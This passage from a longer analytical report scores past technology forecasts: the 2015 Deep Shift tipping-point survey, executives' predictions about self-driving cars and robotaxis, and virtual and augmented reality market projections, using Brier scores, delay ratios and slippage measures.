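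To calculate a Brier score, a grader has to approximate the group's probability for each event with the share of people who expected it. If all 816 people thought an event was 60% likely by 2025, each could sensibly answer "10 years", and the share would be 100% although nobody was more than 60% sure. The share measures how far people agreed on a best guess, so it will often be more extreme than their confidence.

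### What had happened by the end of 2025

Ten years from March 2015 is strictly March 2025, but the verdicts below are based on what had happened by the end of that year. A predicted "first" counts as correct if something fitting the literal words existed anywhere by then, however small. Ten verdicts are doubtful because another reasonable reading would reverse them.

| Tipping point | Average expected year | Share expecting it by 2025 | Happened? | Main reason |
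|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wear clothes connected to the internet | 2022 | 91.2% | No (doubtful) | Few such clothes, but watches might count |
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 2018 | 91.0% | No | Only 74% of people were online |
| 1 trillion sensors connected to the internet | 2022 | 89.2% | No (doubtful) | Would need about 32 per connected device |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86.5% | Yes (doubtful) | Robots prepared hospital medicines from 2010 |
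| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 2023 | 85.5% | No | Smart glasses sold in the millions, not hundreds of millions |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 2023 | 84.4% | No (doubtful) | 74% online, but "presence" is vague |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 2022 | 84.1% | No (doubtful) | Production cars had only some printed parts |
| First government to replace its census with big data | 2023 | 82.9% | No (doubtful) | Several used official registers instead |
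| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | 81.7% | No | No known product |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 2025 | 81.1% | No | The industry was far too small |
| 90% of people use smartphones | 2023 | 80.7% | No | Too few people owned any mobile phone |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 2024 | 78.8% | No | 74% |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 2026 | 78.2% | No | A few thousand vehicles |
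| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | 76.4% | No | No known transplant |
| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75.4% | No (doubtful) | AI assisted human auditors |
| First tax collected via a blockchain | 2023 | 73.1% | Yes (doubtful) | Paid in cryptocurrency, received in ordinary money |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances and devices | 2024 | 69.9% | No | Video took up most of it |
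| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 2025 | 67.2% | No | Private cars were far ahead |
| First city of over 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 2026 | 63.7% | Yes (doubtful) | Thimphu, and reportedly Kota |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 2027 | 57.9% | No | Under 4% on a generous count |
| First AI system on a corporate board | 2026 | 45.2% | Yes (doubtful) | A Kazakh state fund, October 2025 |

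ITU's figures are enough to judge the forecasts about internet access, smartphones and storage. Even among people aged 15 to 24, the best-connected group, 86% were online in 2026. Only 84% of people aged ten and over owned a mobile phone of any kind. The storage forecast was also wrong about the direction of the market. Google began offering free unlimited photo storage in 2015, a few months after the survey, but withdrew the offer in 2021.

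Rough arithmetic is enough to measure several other misses. Consumers spend many trillions of dollars a year on goods, so 5% of that would be at least hundreds of billions, while ITPro put the whole 3D printing market at about $7 billion in 2019. The report includes ride-hailing companies such as Uber in shared trips, and these handled tens of millions of trips a day, while the world has more than a billion private cars.

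The wearables verdict depends on what counts as clothing. Hundreds of millions of people wear smartwatches and fitness bands, and the report uses the Apple Watch as an example. Counting these devices would bring the total much closer to the 820 million wearers the threshold requires.

Nobody has counted the world's connected sensors, but the total was probably well short of a trillion. A trillion would mean an average of about 32 in each of the world's roughly 31 billion connected devices, including phones and computers. A new car can have more than that, but a phone may have a dozen and a simple meter has very few.

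"Digital presence" is a vague term. The report says that ten years earlier it had meant having a phone number, an email address and perhaps a website. By that definition, the share might have reached 80%, at least among adults.

The American company Local Motors showed a car with a printed body in 2014 but closed in 2022 without mass-producing one. Another American company, Czinger, makes a sports car with many printed metal parts in its frame. Czinger's car probably isn't what most respondents meant by a 3D-printed car, but some graders would accept it.

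Whether the prediction about audits came true depends on what "performed" means. Large accounting firms use AI to check transactions and documents, but human auditors still run the audits and sign them.

### Firsts that arrived in an unexpected form

All four events marked as having happened were "firsts", and all four are doubtful. Robots began preparing medicines for hospital patients in San Francisco in October 2010, more than four years before the survey, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy's *Robotic pharmacy aims to free the pharmacist, improve medication safety* (2011). They prepared 350,000 doses without an error during their introduction. The hospital still had human pharmacists and wanted to give them more time with patients. On average, respondents expected the first robotic pharmacist in 2021, so most of them must have had something more advanced in mind or not have known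 about these machines.

The city without traffic lights has a similar history. Business Today's *No red lights, no stops* (2025) describes Kota, in Rajasthan, as India's first city to run entirely without them. Outlook India's *Kota Becomes India’s First Traffic-Light-Free City* says only that the city is "reportedly" free of signals. Outlook India's *In Pictures* calls Kota the second such city in the world after Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan. Thimphu has more than 50,000 people and was known for its hand-waving traffic police long before 2015. The Forum listed this event under "smart cities", where sensors and data would manage the traffic, but Kota relied on flyovers and underpasses.

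Two governments came close to collecting tax through a blockchain. In November 2018 the US state of Ohio opened a website where businesses could pay 23 taxes in cryptocurrency. BitPay, a payment company, converted the cryptocurrency to dollars and sent them to the state. The Ohio Attorney General's *Opinion No. 2019-033* (2019) states that the treasury would never hold cryptocurrency, and concludes that the treasurer could not use the site without a state board's approval. By then the state had suspended the site, and fewer than ten businesses had used it, according to Avalara's *You can’t pay Ohio taxes with bitcoin … for now*.

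The Swiss canton of Zug has a longer-lasting scheme, which has let people and companies pay tax in Bitcoin and Ether since February 2021. The canton raised the limit to 1.5 million francs in March 2023, according to its page *Tax payments with cryptocurrencies*. There too, a company converts the money into francs before the canton receives it, so only the taxpayer uses a blockchain (The Block, *Swiss canton Zug now accepts bitcoin and ether for tax payments*, 2021). That satisfies the prediction's wording, but *Deep Shift* also describes taxes built into the blockchain itself, which neither government tried.

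Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system called SKAI had become an independent voting member of its board. SKAI took part in its first meeting on 17 October 2025, chaired by the prime minister, according to the fund's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that SKAI would be able to vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, asked whether the appointment was "simply a publicity stunt". It may have been a stunt, but the forecast required only a first AI board member, whether or not it was useful.

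The census is the hardest of the ten doubtful cases. In the 1970s, the Nordic countries began replacing census forms with government registers of people, property and social security (Valente, 2019, *Modernizing the census in Europe*). Nine countries planned censuses based entirely on registers for the round held around 2021 (*International context*, Estonia's census website). If registers count as "big-data sources", the event happened decades before the survey.

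The verdict is "no" because Valente treats big data separately, as a source that countries had tested but that still faced legal and technical problems. New Zealand is moving in the direction the respondents expected. In 2025 it decided to build its census mainly from records such as tax, visa and birth data, with surveys to fill the gaps. But Stats NZ's *Technical feasibility* (2024, updated December 2025) gives 2030 as the date for the first full set of results.

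### The group's score

The respondents' shares add up to 16 expected events, but only four happened. Their Brier score is 0.545, more than twice the 0.25 that someone would get by giving every event a 50% chance. The next table shows how much this result depends on the doubtful verdicts.

| Verdicts | Events that happened | Survey group | Says 50% to everything | Says 10% to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
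| As in the list above | 4 of 21 | 0.545 | 0.250 | 0.162 |
| All ten doubtful verdicts flipped | 6 of 21 | 0.413 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| All ten doubtful events happened | 10 of 21 | 0.348 | 0.250 | 0.391 |
| None of the ten happened | 0 of 21 | 0.611 | 0.250 | 0.010 |

With the original verdicts, the group's skill is −1.2 against the 50% forecaster and −2.4 against the 10% forecaster. A forecaster who said that nothing on the list would happen would have scored 0.190, and the group's skill against that forecaster is −1.9.

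Changing any one doubtful verdict moves the group's score by at most 0.04, and changing any combination of them still leaves it above 0.25, the score of someone who said 50% every time. The group could have matched that score only if at least eleven of the 21 events had happened.

The 10% forecaster's good result owes more to luck. There was no clear reason in 2015 to pick exactly 10%, and this forecaster does worse than the group if all the doubtful events count as having happened. Giving every event a 10% chance would score very badly on a list of events that mostly happened.

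Some of the group's poor score may come from treating shares as probabilities. Moving every share halfway towards 50%, so that 90% becomes 70%, improves the score from 0.545 to 0.376, which is still much worse than the 50% forecaster's. The conversion probably exaggerated the respondents' overconfidence rather than creating it.

A rough calibration table shows where they were most overconfident.

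| Share expecting the event by 2025 | Events | Average share | Happened | Happened if all doubtful events count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% | 11 | 85% | 1 (9%) | 6 (55%) |
| 70% to 80% | 5 | 76% | 1 (20%) | 2 (40%) |
| Under 70% | 5 | 61% | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) |

The events that respondents were most confident about seem to have happened least often, but each row has so few events that this could easily be chance. A safer conclusion is that respondents' confidence was of little use in predicting which events would happen. The average share was 67% for the four events that happened and 80% for the seventeen that did not. If we count all the doubtful events as having happened, the averages are 78% and 77%.

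A grader who measured only delay could conclude the opposite about the same survey, that its respondents were too cautious. Leaving out unresolved forecasts would remove 17 of the 21 events, and the remaining four all happened before their average expected year. The robots in San Francisco and the streets of Thimphu already met their forecasts before the survey began. Ohio opened its website in 2018, while the average expected year was 2023, and SKAI joined its board a year early.

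The median delay ratio at the end of 2025 was at least 1.1 with the unresolved forecasts included at their lower bounds. This is a weak bound because a forecast that allowed nine years can be at most one year late after ten. The storage forecast allowed three years, and its ratio was already above 3.3.

### Which kinds of event they got wrong

The 21 events fall fairly naturally into "firsts", which need only one example, thresholds for mass adoption, and shares of some economic activity.

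| Kind of event | Events | Average share | Happened | Possible range | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off firsts | 8 | 74% | 4 | 0 to 6 | 0.396 |
| Mass adoption | 8 | 85% | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0.723 |
| Shares of economic activity | 5 | 70% | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.500 |

*Mass adoption here includes the sensors and the driverless cars. The shares of economic activity are consumer products, audits, home internet traffic, car trips and GDP. The range depends on the doubtful verdicts.*

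A single willing organisation can often bring about a first. Kazakhstan's fund could put an AI system on its board whether or not any other company wanted one, and Ohio could open a website that almost nobody used. The clear failures among the firsts were the printed liver and the implantable phone, which no organisation could bring about just by deciding to. Predicting a first is therefore fairly safe if the only obstacles are legal or administrative, but the event may have little practical importance.

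Respondents were most confident about mass adoption and did worst on it. The share of people online would have had to rise about 5 percentage points a year to go from 43% in 2015 to 90% in 2024. It rose about 3 points a year up to 2025. The people still offline are also harder to reach, since 93% of people in high-income countries were online in 2026 but only 32% in low-income countries.

The Brier score does not reflect the large differences in size among these misses. The internet forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.2, a size error of 0.085. The driverless car forecast was too high by a factor of roughly 10,000, a size error of about 4, because 10% of the vehicles on US roads would be nearly 30 million and there were only a few thousand. The two forecasts still contribute almost equally to the Brier score, at 0.62 and 0.61, because the shares expecting them were almost the same.

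A new method's share of an economy is hard to raise because the method has to displace an established one that may still be growing. But the blockchain forecast did better than its verdict suggests. *Deep Shift* valued all Bitcoin at about $20 billion in 2015, or 0.025% of world GDP, so the share had to grow 400-fold to reach 10%. Cryptocurrencies peaked at a little over $4 trillion in 2025, between 3% and 4% of world GDP. Market value is a crude stand-in for "GDP stored on blockchain", but the report used it, and by that measure the share had grown more than a hundredfold in ten years. A sceptic who expected the share to stay at 0.025% would have been right that it would not reach 10%, but proportionally much further from the actual figure than the forecast was.

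## Self-driving cars

Technology companies and carmakers predicted many dates for the arrival of self-driving cars, but the usual meaning of "self-driving" has changed since then.

### What counts as self-driving

SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards for vehicles, divides automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver can look away in some conditions but must take over on request. A level 4 car never needs a person to take over, though it may work only in a certain area or in good weather. Level 5 would have no such limits, and Brooks notes that no company claims to have reached it.

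People originally pictured a family car that could take them anywhere. By 2026 "self-driving car" usually meant a robotaxi that a company owns and runs within one metropolitan area. The two ideas were already competing in 2016. *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) reports that Elon Musk, chief executive of the electric carmaker Tesla, thought individuals would own the cars and lease them out, while Lyft's John Zimmer thought Lyft would own them. A forecast about family cars can therefore be completely wrong even if a taxi forecast made the same day was only a few years early.

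### The promises

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience the company's self-driving cars within five years. Carmakers mostly set target dates of 2020 or 2021. Nissan said in 2013 that it would have several self-driving models ready by 2020. In the summer of 2016, BMW set 2021 as the date for a fully automated car, and Ford set the same year for a level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, which it would build in high volume for taxi services. General Motors, which owned the start-up Cruise, said in late 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis in big cities in 2019.

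Zimmer's September 2016 essay made bolder numerical predictions. Krisher (2016), writing for the Associated Press in *Exec*, reported that Zimmer expected the first self-driving cars to travel at around 25 miles an hour, in limited areas and not in bad weather, but expected self-driving cars to provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. By 2025, he expected Lyft to have no human drivers and private car ownership to all but end in major US cities. Kokalitcheva pointed out that his timetable required regulation to advance as fast as the technology.

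In *The End of Car Ownership*, a 2017 slide presentation, Emily Castor, then Lyft's director of transportation policy, gave a figure of one billion electric autonomous rides a year by 2025. Her slides put Lyft's total for 2017, all with human drivers, at 350 million.

James Arbib and Tony Seba of RethinkX, a think tank, made the most extreme of the well-known forecasts. In May 2017 they predicted that by 2030, within ten years of regulators approving driverless cars, fleets of electric robotaxis would account for 95% of the miles Americans travel by car.

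Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, has a reputation for caution, but in March 2018 it announced that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its fleet in the first two years of production, by about 2022. That would be enough for a million trips a day.

Musk gave a new date almost every year.

| When Musk said it | What he promised | Due |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 |
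| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 |
| April 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 |
| January 2021 | Teslas drive themselves more reliably than people do | End of 2021 |
| January 2022 | Full self-driving that is safer than a human driver | End of 2022 |
| October 2024 | Teslas drive unsupervised in Texas and California | End of 2025 |
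| 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin, Texas | End of 2025 |

Tesla missed all of these dates, though it came close to keeping part of its October 2024 promise. In January 2026 it began offering rides to the public in Austin with no safety monitor in the car, according to an article in a Chinese business newspaper (刘, 2026, *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务*).

### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. It served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 and reached 14 cities at the start of September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas followed two weeks later. At the end of October, Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities and 15 more that Waymo listed as "up next".

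The best figures on usage come from California, where companies have to report their rides to the state. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles in the state without a rider in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars around to prepare for new areas, but the state's data don't show whether either explanation is right.

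Waymo publishes national figures only occasionally. It gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the 2024 total, and Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 a week in February. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduces a list that puts at least 3,800 Waymo cars on the road, including more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. If California has about 55% of the cars, and cars elsewhere are equally busy, a rough national estimate for September is 640,000 rides a week. Herger's estimate of 4 million a month is much higher, but it starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, which is more than the whole state averaged in July and August.

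One of Waymo's own forecasts falls due within weeks. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and in February its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that it would pass a million paid weekly rides in the US, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026). Waymo will probably fall short. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Waymo had not raised its official weekly figure for eight months, and expected the next one to be about 650,000. At that level, the size error would be about 0.19, which is small for this industry.

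Robotaxis now have a noticeable share of ride-hailing in some American cities. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reported an estimate by the research firm YipitData that they took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Their share of all travel is tiny. Americans make between 700 million and 1.1 billion trips a day, depending on the federal travel survey used. Waymo's 640,000 rides a week are about 91,000 a day, or roughly one trip in ten thousand.

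Tesla's progress is harder to measure. In June 2026 it had 42 robotaxis registered in Texas, only about 20 of them running unsupervised, while Waymo had 577 there, according to 刘. Six months later, Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cited a tracker based on crowd-sourced and public data that put Tesla's fleet above 1,300. Tesla did not say whether its ten million miles included supervised driving. It had announced its first million unsupervised miles only that September, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, so either its cars drove far more in the autumn or the ten million includes supervised miles. Waymo had passed 200 million miles by August.

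At the start of 2026, Brooks ranked Amazon's Zoox a very distant second to Waymo and did not count Tesla's service as truly operational. Zoox was offering free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in vehicles without steering wheels.

China has slightly more robotaxis than the United States. DIGITIMES's *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長* (2026) counted over 6,700 in six Chinese cities and nearly 6,000 in 14 American cities. It put revenue for the year at about $150 million in China and $700 million in the US.

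### How large the errors were

The table gives the delay ratio and size error for nine of these forecasts as of early December 2026. "Over" marks an unresolved forecast.

| Forecast | What happened | Delay ratio | Size error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: public rides within five years | Waymo, near Phoenix, October 2020 | 1.6 | |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy in two years | Unsupervised taxis in Austin, January 2026 | 5.0 | |
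| Ford, 2016: high-volume level 4 car in 2021 | Never built | Over 1.9 | |
| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides within five years | Very few | Over 2.0 | |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis in 2019 | Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco, June 2022 | 2.2 | |
| Lyft, 2017: a billion autonomous rides in 2025 | 15 million, by Waymo | Over 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Waymo, 2018: 20,000 Jaguars by about 2022 | 1,500 in May 2025 | Over 1.8 | 1.1 |
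| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis by the end of 2020 | About 1,300 in December 2026 | Over 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Musk, 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin that year | 60 at most | Over 1.8 | 0.9 |

The verdicts tend to favor the forecasters. In 2015, most people would not have taken "complete autonomy" to mean a few cars in Austin, and General Motors had promised a service at scale. For Waymo's Jaguars and Musk's million robotaxis, the table uses fleet counts from years after the deadline, because a count of zero would make the size error infinite. The last delay ratio runs only to June 2026 because it is unclear how many of Tesla's cars are in Austin now.

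These forecasts are well known partly because they failed, so the table can't show how often such forecasts come true. The three that came true required only that a first service start somewhere. Those that named a large number are still unresolved, with shortfalls ranging from about eightfold to nearly eight-hundredfold. Kothari notes that Musk's pay package, which Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025, includes a target of a million robotaxis.

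Lyft also made a direction error. It sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021, and another company's cars now provide most of the driverless rides in the US. Lyft gave 828 million rides in 2024, not far off the predicted billion, but nearly all of them had a human driver. Car ownership did not collapse either. About nine in ten American households still have a car, and around seven in ten do even in San Francisco, where robotaxis are most common.

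RethinkX's forecast has four years left. Waymo's passengers in California travelled about 17 million miles in the third quarter, which suggests roughly 125 million a year nationally. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so reaching 95% of that by the end of 2030 would take more than a 20,000-fold increase. Miles would have to double every three and a half months, while California's rides double every 20 months at September's growth rate.

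Brooks has a larger collection, a 2017 chart of twenty predictions by major executives. Eighteen were due by January 2026. He marked them all as failures and said none had come true even late, although some had been due seven years earlier. If the predictions were independent, eighteen failures out of eighteen would be unlikely with a true success rate above about 15%. But they were not independent, because the executives all underestimated the same technical problem and read each other's announcements. The chart is therefore only weak evidence of how often executives are wrong in general, though it is strong evidence that the industry was wrong about self-driving cars.

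His second claim, that nothing on the chart has happened, even late, depends partly on a strict definition of "driverless", which he also applies to his own forecasts.

### Scoring the sceptics

Brooks never edits the wording or dates of his 2018 car predictions. He adds a dated comment when something relevant happens, and once a year passes, he colours it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He later added a category, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened but, in his view, hidden human help means it has not.

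| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | If remote help is allowed | If remote help is not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right, or wrong by three months | Not yet |
| The same in 10 major cities | 2025 | Right | Not yet |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Probably right | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Not yet |
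| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet | Not yet |

*The 10-city forecast also required cars that people drive themselves at other times, which no service uses. The verdict ignores that condition.*

The first verdict depends on whether the Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo opened its service to the public in October 2020, count as a major city. The 2032 forecast is more important. By 2024 anyone in San Francisco could call a driverless Waymo, and Brooks concedes that the service "looks and feels like" what he had described. He had allowed fourteen years, but something similar arrived in about six and a half, a delay ratio of 0.46.

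He disputes the verdict on two grounds. First, Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. This is a fair complaint about "arbitrary" locations, though it might also apply to some Uber rides. Second, remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck. He argues that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that needed no further human control once it had a destination, which is also what level 4 is supposed to mean.

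Krisher's 2016 article gives some support to his memory of how people used the word. In it, Timothy Carone, a Notre Dame professor, said that cars able to carry people on their own were probably at least a decade away, and that remote operators would instead take control in difficult situations. Carone evidently thought a car that relied on remote operators was different from one that drove on its own. But he was imagining something like a drone pilot, whereas Waymo's staff typically answer a question or suggest a path, and the car does the driving. SAE's standard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, and a car that receives only assistance can still be level 4.

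Remote assistance also appears rarer in California's data than Brooks supposed. He wrote that people believed it happened every few miles. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote-assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, which is one every 206 miles, or about four per hundred rides. The true rate may be higher if the state's category excludes help that staff give while a car is moving.

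On balance, the 2032 forecast looks wrong. Most people in 2018 would have called a taxi with no driver in it driverless, and Brooks chose the wording. His reading is still useful in practice, because a service that needs staff every few hundred miles has different costs from one that needs none.

Carone also deserves a mixed score. His forecast of "at least a decade" was too long if Waymo's 2020 service counts, but he foresaw the use of remote staff, which hardly any of the executives mentioned.

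The 50-city forecast should hold. In January 2026 Brooks expected Waymo to grow from five cities to ten that year, after which it would need a fivefold increase in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo reached 15 by the autumn, so it would now have to more than triple that number, and even the 15 cities listed as "up next" would bring the total only to 30. The count also depends on how a city is defined. Waymo treats the Phoenix area as one city, but it also serves Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, which are themselves among the 100 biggest. Counting municipalities instead of metropolitan areas would bring the total closer to 50.

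One of his recent judgements already looks wrong. In the same scorecard, he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never happened. By December, such a car, the Cybercab, was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas.

### Why the cars came late

A self-driving car that handles ordinary traffic well can still fail in rare situations, and there are many of them. Brooks describes one from November 2025, when a delivery truck had stopped on his steep San Francisco street with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past while he stood in its way. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned around. Engineers can fix such a case after seeing it, but they cannot list all the others in advance.

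The rarity of serious accidents also makes safety slow to prove. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the distance in 2016. If a car has a probability *r* of a fatal accident per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is about e<sup>−*rn*</sup>. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *r*, a company needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

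*n* = ln(20) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

Human drivers in the US were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. If there were one death, they would need about 435 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. A forecaster in 2016 could have done this calculation before promising a mass service by 2021. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million miles.

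Less serious collisions provide evidence much sooner. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, counting any contact, however minor, down from 291 in the second quarter. The third-quarter rate was 6.0 per million miles, the lowest of the seven quarters in Hubbard's series.

Remote staff let companies start before their software can handle everything, but the staff then become a bottleneck. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, a backlog of requests built up, and waiting cars blocked intersections until the company suspended the service. The confirmation rule had worked in smaller power cuts with a smaller fleet. According to Brooks, Waymo also pays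 people around $20 through an app for jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

This help does not get cheaper as rides increase. Hubbard found that cars made 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Stops increase with miles driven, so the growing number of miles without passengers adds to the cost.

Robotaxi companies cannot release their product everywhere at once, as software companies usually do. In each city they have to map the streets, test, build depots and hire people to clean and charge the cars. Mawakana said that Waymo can sometimes go from mapping to paid rides in months, but that places without rules for robotaxis take much longer. Service then opens in stages. Waymo admitted riders gradually in San Diego and Tampa from the start of September 2026, and its *From the road* (2026) announced six weeks later that anyone could use the app there.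 Denver will be Waymo's first real test of carrying paying passengers in heavy snow.

Permits can hold up a service that is otherwise ready. California's regulator approved Waymo's expansion from five counties to 18 in August 2026. In London, Waymo had planned to start commercial rides in September but still had no permit when the month began, Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*. Regulation explains less of Tesla's delay, since Texas has few restrictions. According to 刘, Musk said he was waiting for a better version of the software before adding many cars.

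All of this requires patient investors. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October (both figures from Hong). The owners of two rivals gave up sooner. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. Its owner, General Motors, suspended the service within weeks and shut down the robotaxi business in December 2024.

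### Dates that kept moving

People in the industry revised their forecasts as these problems appeared. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed industry managers and experts in 2021 and 2023. Respondents to the second survey expected the higher levels of automation to arrive two to three years later, on average, than respondents to the first.

The useful measure here is the slippage per year.

slippage = change in the expected date ÷ time between the two forecasts

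A slippage of 0 means the predicted date does not change. At 1, the event stays the same number of years away, and above 1 it gets further away. McKinsey's respondents had a slippage of 1 to 1.5, so after two years of work they thought the technology was at least as far away as before. Their answers would have been more useful to a client as a warning than as a prediction of the date.

In December 2015, Musk expected complete autonomy at the end of 2017, and in October 2024 he expected unsupervised driving by the end of 2025. His predicted date had slipped eight years in a little under nine, a slippage of about 0.9 years per year.

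If slippage stays constant at some value *s* below 1, the delay ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). For example, if a predicted date slips by half a year every year, the wait is twice as long as forecast. Applying this rule to Musk's October 2024 forecast would have turned fourteen months into about thirteen years. Tesla gave its first unsupervised public rides after fifteen months, but with about 20 cars in one city, whereas Musk had promised unsupervised driving in ordinary customers' cars across two states.

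## Virtual and augmented reality

Forecasters overestimated headset sales by a factor of about thirty, even though headsets faced few of the obstacles that delayed robotaxis. Companies could sell them in dozens of countries at once, without city permits, street maps or depots, and several finished products were on sale by the end of 2016.

A virtual reality headset replaces the wearer's view with a computer-generated scene. A mixed reality headset also has cameras that film the room, so it can add images to the wearer's view of it. Most headsets sold today are mixed reality headsets, and the counts below combine both types.

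### Forecasts built on the smartphone

In January 2016 Goldman Sachs published three scenarios for 2025, named after the speed of adoption.

| Scenario for 2025 | Hardware | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

The hardware figures cover only the headsets, not the computers that run them. In the base case, manufacturers would ship 125 million headsets a year, which implies an average price of $360. The software figure is the total for nine uses. The largest was video games, at $11.6 billion from 216 million users, followed by healthcare, at $5.1 billion from only 3.4 million users.

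Goldman charted its scenarios alongside smartphone shipments from 2004 and tablet shipments from 2010, and noted that it assumed far slower adoption than either. The comparison made 125 million look cautious because smartphones and tablets were two of the most successful gadgets ever sold. The chart left out products that stayed small, such as the 3D television.

Smartphones and tablets could also replace devices people already owned, while hardly anyone in 2016 had an old headset to replace. Other charts in the same report show smartphones as a share of all phones sold, and tablets as a share of tablets and notebooks combined. People whose old phone had worn out only had to choose a smartphone as their next one.

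The advisory firm Digi-Capital based its forecast even more directly on smartphones. In *Augmented and virtual reality to hit $150 billion, disrupting mobile by 2020*, its managing director, Merel (2015), admitted that there was little track record to analyse, so he assumed that augmented reality had roughly the same potential market as smartphones and tablets, with similar prices and hundreds of millions of users. He expected virtual reality to be a much smaller market, made up mostly of gamers.

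| Published | Forecast | Augmented reality | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | $150 billion by 2020 | $120 billion | $30 billion |
| Early 2016 | $120 billion by 2020 | Not given | Not given |
| Early 2017 | $108 billion by 2021 | $83 billion | $25 billion |
| January 2019 | $80 to $90 billion by 2023 | $70 to $75 billion | $10 to $15 billion |

Merel made the first cut within a year. He explained in UploadVR's *Analyst Shaves $30 Billion Off Mixed Reality Market Projection for 2020* (2016) that Microsoft and others had decided to sell to businesses first, so he now expected augmented reality to reach consumers mostly in 2017 instead of 2016. Between the first and last forecasts in the table, made a little under four years apart, the due date moved three years later, a slippage of about 0.8, and the predicted market size fell by at least 40%.

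Virtual and augmented reality revenue totaled between $6 billion and $7 billion in 2018, judging by the figures in Advanced Television's *For AR/VR 2.0 to live, 1.0 must die* (2019). Even if revenue had tripled by 2020, the original forecast for that year would have been more than seven times too high, a size error of about 0.9.

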